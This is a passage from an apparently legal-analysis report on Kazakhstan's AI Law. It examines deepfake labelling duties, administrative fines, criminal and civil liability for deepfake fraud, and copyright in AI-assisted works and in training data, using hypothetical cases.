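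The company can meet its labelling duty by building both marks into every video. If the man then crops out the caption, he violates Article 21(2), which isn't limited to owners and holders. If the company's terms forbid removing the marks, as Article 15(1)(1) allows, he probably also violates Article 16(2), which requires users to follow the established rules. The social network also distributes the video, but Article 21 does not mention platforms.

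If the company adds no marks, its duty to add them is clearer than how that duty would be enforced. The bans in Article 17(3) apply "on the territory of Kazakhstan", but Article 21 doesn't mention territory, so it is unclear when a company without a Kazakh office has to label its videos. Collecting a small fine abroad also may not be worth the effort.

If the man instead downloads an open system (Article 17(4)) and runs it on his own computer, he probably becomes its holder and has to inform viewers himself under Article 21(3). A fraudster's duties therefore depend on where the software runs, which is an odd result of placing the duty on owners and holders.

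### Cartoons, routine texts and AI services

A studio in Almaty might use AI to make a cartoon about a talking fox. The cartoon imitates no real person. It shows events that never happened, but the word "imitate" in Article 1(4) suggests something that could pass for real. On that reading, the cartoon and a delivery notice written by a chatbot need neither mark. An invented news report about a flood would need both, even though it is only text. Advertisements with a lifelike model who does not exist are harder to classify, because Article 1(4) doesn't specify that the imitated person must be real.

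Some summaries make the labelling duty look broader than it is. EY explains synthetic results as "deepfakes, generated content", and QazMonitor's headline, *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Lack of AI Content Labeling*, refers to AI content in general, but most AI-made text and pictures fall outside Article 1(4).

The studio may still have to disclose its use of AI. Article 21(1) requires that users be told when goods, works or services were produced or provided with AI systems. It doesn't specify who must tell them, though the seller is the obvious candidate, and it doesn't require a machine-readable mark. Law No. 231-VIII separately requires sellers to tell consumers about the risks of products with AI components. Khamidullina and Greshnikov note that sellers can do this on packaging, on labels or in the product's documents. This duty would cover a toy with a built-in chatbot even if the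 toy never produced a deepfake.

Labelling is also separate from users' rights to information about automated decisions (Article 7(2)) and to an explanation of results that affect their rights (Article 16(1)(4)). Users may ask what data a decision was based on, as far as the user agreement allows (Article 16(1)(5)). A customer whose bank uses AI to refuse loans could try to rely on these provisions, but the donors in the Pavlodar case could not, because the system made no decision about them.

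EY says the right to information includes confirmation that a neural network generated the content. Article 16 does not mention such confirmation. Article 16(1)(4) comes closest, but although the video affects the singer's rights, the singer is not a user of the system.

### The fines in Article 641-1

The penalties are in Article 641-1 of the Code of Administrative Offences. By EY's account, it contains two offences:

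1. The owner or holder of an AI system fails to inform users about synthetic results that may mislead them.
2. The owner or holder fails to manage the risks of a high-risk system, and this harms people's health or well-being, creates or spreads prohibited or false information, or leads to discrimination, human rights violations or other harm. This offence applies only if the conduct is not a crime.

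Ulitin, in *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Misuse of Artificial Intelligence*, instead writes that the disclosure offence applies to "owners or users", and does not limit the second offence to high-risk systems. EY's version is more likely to be right about who is liable, because it matches Article 21(3) of the AI Law. "Users" may be a loose translation of *vladelets*, the Russian word for holder. If EY is right, Article 641-1 does not apply to a man in Pavlodar who merely used a website.

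The second offence mentions false information, but it probably doesn't cover the video either, because a video generator is hardly a high-risk system. It causes no emergency if it goes offline (Article 17(1)).

Ulitin gives these fines, which are the same for both offences. The sums in tenge are for 2026.

| Offender | First violation | Repeat violation |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 15 MCI (64,875 tenge) | 30 MCI (129,750 tenge) |
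| Small business or non-profit | 20 MCI (86,500 tenge) | 50 MCI (216,250 tenge) |
| Medium-sized business | 30 MCI (129,750 tenge) | 70 MCI (302,750 tenge) |
| Large business | 100 MCI (432,500 tenge) | 200 MCI (865,000 tenge) |

The higher fines apply to violations repeated within a year. EY puts the first fine at $127.50 for an individual and $850 for a large company. QazMonitor also reports that large companies that repeat a violation may have their AI systems suspended or banned, but EY and Ulitin list only fines. If QazMonitor is right, a large company would worry far more about a suspension than about a fine of 865,000 tenge.

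The fines alone are a weak deterrent. Even if the man in Pavlodar were liable, he would owe about 2 percent of what he collected, which thirteen donations would cover. The fine may work better on a small advertising agency, since adding a caption costs less than paying 86,500 tenge. The fines would do little to deter large companies. By comparison, the European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for breaches of its transparency duties (Article 99(4)).

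Khamidullina and Greshnikov agree that the fines are not significant for medium and large businesses, but expect attention from regulators and the media to harm banks, telecom operators and digital platforms more than the fines would. This is plausible for companies with a reputation to protect in Kazakhstan, but less so for an obscure foreign website.

The chance of being caught also matters. The Republic of Kazakhstan (2026) amended the Code in January so that offenders can be held liable when software linked to the state register of administrative cases detects an offence (Article 31 of the Code). In principle, such software could look for missing labels, but it would first have to recognize which videos are fake, because genuine videos have no AI label either. Offenders caught automatically may pay half the fine if they pay within seven days (Article 811 of the Code).

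Little evidence yet shows how the authorities will apply Article 641-1. Khamidullina and Greshnikov cite no fine imposed under it, and contrast court practice on AI with the well-developed practice on personal data breaches. Rustembekova and Zhagalov (2026), in *The current state of legal regulation of artificial intelligence*, also point to a "lack of established case law".

### Deepfakes and the criminal law

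The Senate discussed almost exactly this kind of fraud on 23 October 2025, according to its transcript. Senator Serik Shaidarov said even specialists struggle to tell deepfakes from real footage. He described video calls in which fraudsters pose as relatives and ask for urgent transfers, and asked what the government planned to do. Vice-minister Mun replied that mandatory labels would keep people from reusing content to make deepfakes. On phone fraud, he said officials were working on systems to detect faked voices and on controls over imported SIM cards.

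Mun's faith in labels seems misplaced. They help honest publishers and their audiences, but a fraudster has every reason to leave them off.

Senate chairman Ashimbayev interrupted to say that the issue went beyond calls. He described social media videos in which people appear to support events or ask for money for a fund, though they would never do so. He argued that people, not the program, make these fakes and should answer for fraud, blackmail or illegal collection of money. He wanted parliament to work on tougher liability without delay.

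Smyshlyayeva agreed, but gave two reasons why the AI bill contained no criminal penalties. The first was that changes to the Criminal Code need a separate act. The second was that existing tools rarely catch well-made deepfakes unless someone complains, which she said is why most countries punish the unlawful act committed with a deepfake, such as fraud, disinformation or damage to a reputation, rather than making the deepfake.

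This approach suits the Pavlodar case well because the singer is likely to complain and the payments can be traced. Prosecutors would have to prove that the man deceived people for money, but not which software he used or whether he was its holder. The approach works less well for fakes that spread widely but cause no measurable loss. The labelling duty may be the only rule that applies to them, and its penalty does not seem to cover people who merely use someone else's system.

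Smyshlyayeva also said that the Criminal Code treats the use of "information systems" as an aggravating circumstance in fraud. She thought that term too narrow for AI and had proposed replacing it with "informatization object" in another bill. It is unclear whether parliament adopted her wording, and the Digital Code's new terms have since made it outdated. Fraud with a deepfake is a crime either way, so the change would affect only how severely a court could punish it.

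### Compensation and insurance

A fine does not return the donors' money, but they could claim compensation under the Civil Code, to which Article 24(1) of the AI Law refers. Khamidullina and Greshnikov expect courts to apply the Code's general rules on harm, which require the claimant to prove an unlawful act, fault and a direct causal link. These should be easy to prove against the man in Pavlodar once the police find him. The singer could also claim, because the lawyers expect compensation to cover reputational harm and sometimes moral harm.

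The donors might prefer to sue the website's owner, which is easier to find and probably has more money. Article 21(5) makes owners and holders responsible for ensuring that a system's results comply with Kazakh law, so the fraudulent video could count as their violation. Missing labels, or a site that lets anyone use a celebrity's face, would be evidence of fault, so the lawyers' warning that fault is nearly impossible to prove applies less here than to an error deep inside a model. Causation would be harder to prove than fault, because the man's own deception comes between the software and the loss.

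The website may run on a model that another company developed. The AI Law does not define a developer, but Khamidullina and Greshnikov argue that developers are still liable on general grounds, because Article 8(2) covers everyone involved in creating a system. They also propose making developers strictly liable, without proof of fault, for design defects such as missing safeguards, and limiting users' liability where the developer built in no basic safeguards. That limit is fair to someone who did not know what the law allowed, but it should not help a deliberate fraudster.

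Rustembekova and Zhagalov propose adding a fourth paragraph to Article 917 of the Civil Code, which contains only general grounds for liability. The owner or operator of an AI system would have to pay for damage the system causes regardless of fault, except in cases of force majeure or intentional acts by the victim. This would help a patient injured after an AI program misread an X-ray, but it looks too broad for deepfakes because it has no exception for intentional acts by a third party. A company that labelled every video might have to pay for fraud committed by a user who removed the labels. Victims would still have to prove causation, which Rustembekova and Zhagalov describe as difficult.

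Insurance could pay victims when the person liable cannot. The Mazhilis' September text provided only for voluntary insurance, which senator Bektayev said left victims unprotected. Akkuzhina said the Senate's amendment would allow compulsory insurance too. Mun thought it was too early to require insurance for medium-risk systems because the ministry would first have to study the market. He said the ministry was already working on compulsory insurance for high-risk systems, to go in a later version of the law.

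Under the final wording of Article 24(2), nobody has to insure an AI system until another law requires it. Even the scheme Mun described would probably not help the donors in Pavlodar, because a video generator is unlikely to be high-risk.

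## An AI-assisted song and a novel used for training under the copyright rules

A hypothetical songwriter in Taraz releases two songs made with the same AI music generator. For the first, she types one line requesting a song about autumn in the steppe and posts the output unchanged. For the second, she writes the lyrics, adds six pages of instructions on melody, instruments and mood, generates forty versions, combines the best parts and re-records the chorus. A café chain then uses both songs in its advertising without asking her.

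Under Article 23(1) of the AI Law, copyright protects a work created using an AI system only if a person made a creative contribution to it. The one-line song almost certainly fails this test, so copyright does not stop the café chain from using it. The second song very likely passes, because the lyrics, the choice of parts and the new chorus are the songwriter's own.

A prompt can also have its own copyright. Article 23(2) protects "text requests" that result from a person's intellectual creative activity. Article 1(15) defines a text request as any written or electronic task or message that a user sends to an AI system to get a result. According to the Senate of Kazakhstan's transcript, Smyshlyayeva told senators that prompts for a three-minute video can run to 100 or 200 pages because they contain all the director's and scriptwriter's decisions, and the AI system only carries them out.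 She described a one-line request for a clip about autumn as a "primitive" prompt with no value.

Many prompts fall in between. The Taraz songwriter's lyrics clearly qualify, but her notes on instruments are closer to a recipe and might not qualify.

### Owning the prompt and owning the song

Berekmoinov (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence And Copyright* that copyright in a prompt does not automatically extend to the output. The prompt may be protected as a text, while protection of the output depends on how much a person contributed to creating and refining it.

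The difference matters if a rival copies only part of the song. The lyrics appear in both the prompt and the song, so anyone who sings them copies the songwriter's text, regardless of who or what composed the music. But if the rival keeps the melody and writes new words, her copyright in the prompt is of little use, because the melody does not reproduce her six pages. She would have to show that she contributed creatively to the melody. Conversely, someone who types one line and then spends a week editing the result may own the song but not the prompt.

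Smyshlyayeva's video example is easier, because a prompt that fixes every scene is also strong evidence of a creative contribution to the film.

The law doesn't specify how large the human contribution must be. Smyshlyayeva called weighing it one of the hardest problems in the world, and said the drafters had followed foreign court practice without finding successful cases. *Kazakhstan Adopts its First AI Law* (Batakliev, 2026) still described the threshold as undefined in March. Article 23(1) does not require a "substantial" contribution, so a small one may be enough. But read literally, the article would then protect a whole song, including everything the generator made, if a person wrote one line of the chorus. Protecting only what the person contributed would be more sensible.

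A decision by Kazakhstan's National Institute of Intellectual Property, which registers copyright, supports the same conclusion. Berekmoinov reports that in 2023 the institute refused to register *Aisha vs. Albasty*, a graphic novel made with ChatGPT's help. After the application was revised to cover the novel as a composite work, with a person as the author of its composition and structure, the institute issued a certificate on 31 December 2025. The AI Law was not yet in force, so the older copyright rules already allowed this. The certificate presumably doesn't give the author rights in each generated picture. By the same logic, the songwriter would own her lyrics, her chorus and the arrangement of the parts, but perhaps not a guitar solo she left as generated.

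In a dispute, she would need records. Berekmoinov suggests file versions, editing histories, drafts, prompts and correspondence, and adds that the labels and notices required by Article 21 may help establish where content came from. Those labels and notices would show that she used AI, but not how much of the work was hers.

### How the rule on AI output developed

Article 23 of the undated early draft was headed "intellectual property rights" in works created with AI, but its only sentence referred to existing copyright law. Astana Hub reported that when Mazhilis deputies asked in May 2025 who owns works created by AI, they were told that the rights go to the system's owner, though the topic needed further study. On that view, the company behind the music generator would have owned both songs.

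The May answer was hard to reconcile with the draft. Article 16(1)(3) of the draft already let users protect "their rights" to intellectual property created with AI systems, which assumes that users can have such rights. The same provision is in the final law.

By September, the Mazhilis' text contained the current paragraphs 2 to 5. Its paragraph 1 denied copyright to works created "by" AI systems without a creative contribution. The Senate changed this to protect works created "using" AI systems with such a contribution. The two versions are logically equivalent, since both deny copyright where nobody contributed, but the new wording makes it clearer that AI is a tool and that the person claiming copyright has to show a contribution. Before senators voted on the change, Smyshlyayeva told them that a contribution would need to be proved.

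Neither version specifies who owns a protected work. Senator Bektayev asked who holds the rights when a system is used commercially, and how the developer, operator and user divide them, but nobody replied. Under Kazakhstan's ordinary copyright law, only natural persons can be authors, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Kazakhstan Adopts AI Law*, so a company that owns the generator cannot be the author. The company's copyright in its software, which Berekmoinov traces to Article 23 of the Digital Code, does not make it the author of the songs either.

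The company could still try to obtain the songwriter's rights through its user agreement (Article 15(1)(1)). The one-line song would have no copyright to transfer. The agreement might restrict what the songwriter does with that song, but it would not bind the café chain, which never signed it. Berekmoinov expects contracts with designers and marketing agencies to start dealing with prompts and outputs separately.

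### A novel in the training data

In another invented case, a company in Almaty buys one copy of an e-book by a novelist in Semey and trains a chatbot on it without asking for permission. Paragraphs 3 to 5 of Article 23 apply.

Under paragraph 3, the free use of works for education or science doesn't cover training, so the company can't avoid asking for permission by calling its project research. A university would be in the same position, because the paragraph has no exception for non-commercial training.

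Paragraph 4 provides that training "shall not imply" using a work in ways that belong to the author's rights, such as reproduction, distribution or adaptation. This could mean either of two things:

- Training is never a use that copyright covers, so the company does not infringe the novelist's copyright by training on her book.
- Permission to train does not include permission to reproduce, distribute or adapt the book.

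Wolters Kluwer adopts the first reading, and Smyshlyayeva in effect did the same when she told senators that training does not directly infringe copyright. The second reading would protect authors better, but it leaves open whether the copying needed for training is itself reproduction. Under either reading, the company is responsible under Article 21(5) if the chatbot prints whole chapters for its users, because that is no longer training.

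Paragraph 5 allows training only if neither the author nor another copyright holder has forbidden it in machine-readable form. If the novelist has sold her rights to a publisher, it seems either of them can forbid the training, even if the other would welcome it.

The three paragraphs are consistent if paragraph 5 creates a separate right to refuse training. Paragraph 4 then keeps training outside ordinary copyright, and paragraph 3 stops developers from using the exceptions to get around a ban. Without that separate right, the paragraphs seem to contradict each other, because if training uses none of the author's rights, the company needs no exception for science, and it is unclear what right the author exercises by forbidding training.

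Under this reading, training isn't a use that copyright covers, so a company that ignores the novelist's ban may not infringe copyright, and she may be unable to rely on the remedies for infringement. The fines in Article 641-1 of the Code of Administrative Offences do not seem to cover training that breaches a ban. She could claim compensation under the Civil Code, but she would have to prove a loss, which is hard when her book is one of millions. Under the second reading of paragraph 4, she could at least argue that the company copied her book without permission.

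### Learning like a person

Smyshlyayeva defended the rule by comparing a model to a person who learns from works of art. She argued that the system does not reproduce the works or profit from broadcasting them, and that any copy is temporary.

The comparison with a human reader is limited, because Article 23(5) lets an author forbid the use of her novel to train a model, though she cannot forbid a person to learn from it. Berekmoinov also notes that, in engineering terms, training involves copying and transforming data, and that the line between training and reproduction is still debated.

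Not all the copies are temporary. The AI Law provides for data libraries, which people may store, distribute and transfer to new owners. If the Almaty company got the novel from such a library, whoever compiled the library made a lasting copy. Article 27(2) requires owners and holders of data libraries to comply with copyright law, so the novelist may have a stronger claim against them than against the company that trained the model. Article 27(5) also requires each library to include its producer's name in machine-readable form, but this helps her only if she can access the library.

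She could also rely on the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, which takes precedence over the AI Law because Kazakhstan has ratified it (Article 2(2)). Article 9 of the Convention gives authors control over reproduction "in any manner or form", and Article 5(2) forbids making the exercise of their rights depend on formalities. If a court decides that training reproduces the novel, she could argue that she does not need a machine-readable notice to object. The company could reply that the Convention allows limited exceptions for reproduction, or that training is not reproduction.

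### A ban that software can read

Smyshlyayeva also said that bans have to be machine-readable because AI systems read millions of items. People cannot handle bans one by one, and it would be impossible to check whether a work had been used, so the process has to be automated.

A machine-readable ban allows a developer's software to detect and skip the novel, but it gives the novelist no way to check whether the software did so. Article 23 does not require developers to publish lists of the works they used. Article 27(1) gives the owners and holders of data libraries a right to information about trained models, but does not extend that right to authors whose books are in those libraries.

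As with labels, the format of the novelist's ban depends on the AI ministry's procedure. A standard code in the e-book file would be safer than a sentence on the copyright page. A language model can read ordinary sentences (Article 1(14)), but such a sentence may not meet the recognition test in Article 22(2). On her website she could use robots.txt, a common file that tells automated programs which pages to avoid, but it would not cover a pirated copy on another site. Article 23(5) doesn't require her to attach the ban to every copy, but without a central register a developer may never find it.

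Wolters Kluwer objects that the opt-out resembles a new exclusive right that neither the Civil Code nor the Copyright Law recognizes, and that no mechanisms exist to comply with machine-readable bans. The first objection is largely right, though the opt-out is weaker than an ordinary exclusive right because the author's silence counts as permission, whereas others normally have to obtain it. The second is overstated if it refers to technology, because tools like robots.txt exist, but Article 23 lacks a recognized format and a way to find out about violations.

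Berekmoinov expects courts to ask whether a developer knew of a ban and had to take it into account. Knowledge may matter for fault, but Article 23(5) makes training unlawful whenever a valid ban exists, even if the developer did not notice it. If the novelist adds a ban after training has ended, it probably applies only from then on. The law does not require the company to delete or retrain its model.

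The European Union's 2019 copyright directive starts from the opposite assumption, that text and data mining can involve copying covered by copyright. Article 4 of the directive permits mining unless the rightholder has opted out, which for online content is done by machine-readable means. Article 3 also lets research organizations mine works for scientific research, and rightholders cannot opt out of this. Article 23(3) of the AI Law does not give Kazakh universities the same freedom.

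### Paying authors

Article 23 gives the novelist no right to a fee, even if she would accept the training in return for payment. She can forbid training and offer the company a licence, but one novel gives her little bargaining power.

In October 2025, senator Assem Rakhmetova asked whether there would be platforms and licences that let authors control the use of their works, and how authors would be compensated. Vice-minister Mun replied that AI needs a lot of information to develop, and that authors who object can forbid the use of their content. He said that a platform where authors could earn money from reuse was a good idea, and that the ministry had already looked at it and would consider it again as such relationships develop.

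Mun also said that a developer who reuses characters or lines to make and profit from something new must notify the author, and that such reuse is allowed unless the author has banned it. Mun was confusing training, which is all that Article 23(5) covers, with using a work in a new product. If the Almaty company sold a sequel with the novelist's characters, it could not rely on her failure to ban training.

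The state has since launched a royalty platform, but none of its announced stages covers AI training. The platform covers contracts, records of use and payments by organizations that collect royalties for many authors. According to Mukanov (2026), in *Гонорары - автоматом*, broadcasters joined in January 2026 and theatres and cinemas in July, and cafés, restaurants and hotels are due to follow on 1 January 2027.

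The platform may matter more to the songwriter in Taraz. It monitors radio and television around the clock and identifies music by title, performer and an international recording code. None of these shows whether a person contributed creatively, so a song AI generated from a one-line prompt could earn royalties if someone registers it as an ordinary work. Authors and their societies enter the data, and the platform has complete information on only about 7,000 of more than 164,000 works.

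The copyright rules may change again. According to Prokhorov's *В защиту авторских прав* (2026), the new Constitution provides for the first time that the law protects intellectual property. Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov has also told ministries to prepare new ways to protect intellectual property online by 1 July 2027, according to Astana TV's *Пиратский контент вытесняет легальный* (2026). The announced aim is to fight piracy. The copyright expert Temirlan Tulegenov has suggested an association of rightholders with its own register. Such a register could also record which authors forbid training on their work, giving developers one place to check.
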